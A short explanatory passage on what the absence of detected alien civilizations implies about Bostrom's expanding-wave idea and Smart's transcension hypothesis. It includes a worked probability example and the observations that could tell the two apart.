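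Such high figures are possible even when the average number of civilizations is large. For example, if a galaxy is equally likely to have 1,000 civilizations or none, the average is 500, but there is a 50% chance that the galaxy is empty.

This limits what we can infer about the singularity from silence. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that no other civilizations exist, a 25% chance that visible ones do, and a 25% chance that only hidden ones do. If a perfect search then finds no visible civilizations, the chance of an empty universe rises to 67% and the chance of hidden civilizations to 33%, so an empty universe is still twice as likely. The null result counts against Bostrom's wave being common, but it doesn't favour Smart's hypothesis over an empty universe. It also doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is impossible, because perhaps no other civilization has advanced far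 enough to start one.

Smart's hypothesis makes predictions that could separate the two. Radio leakage from a young civilization should reliably stop as the civilization enters its singularity. Planets with signs of life should also be rarer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where older civilizations would already have left. But astronomers have detected no alien radio leakage and have no map of planets with signs of life. Even if they found such a ring, they would have to rule out natural causes, such as the greater number of exploding stars near the centre of the galaxy.
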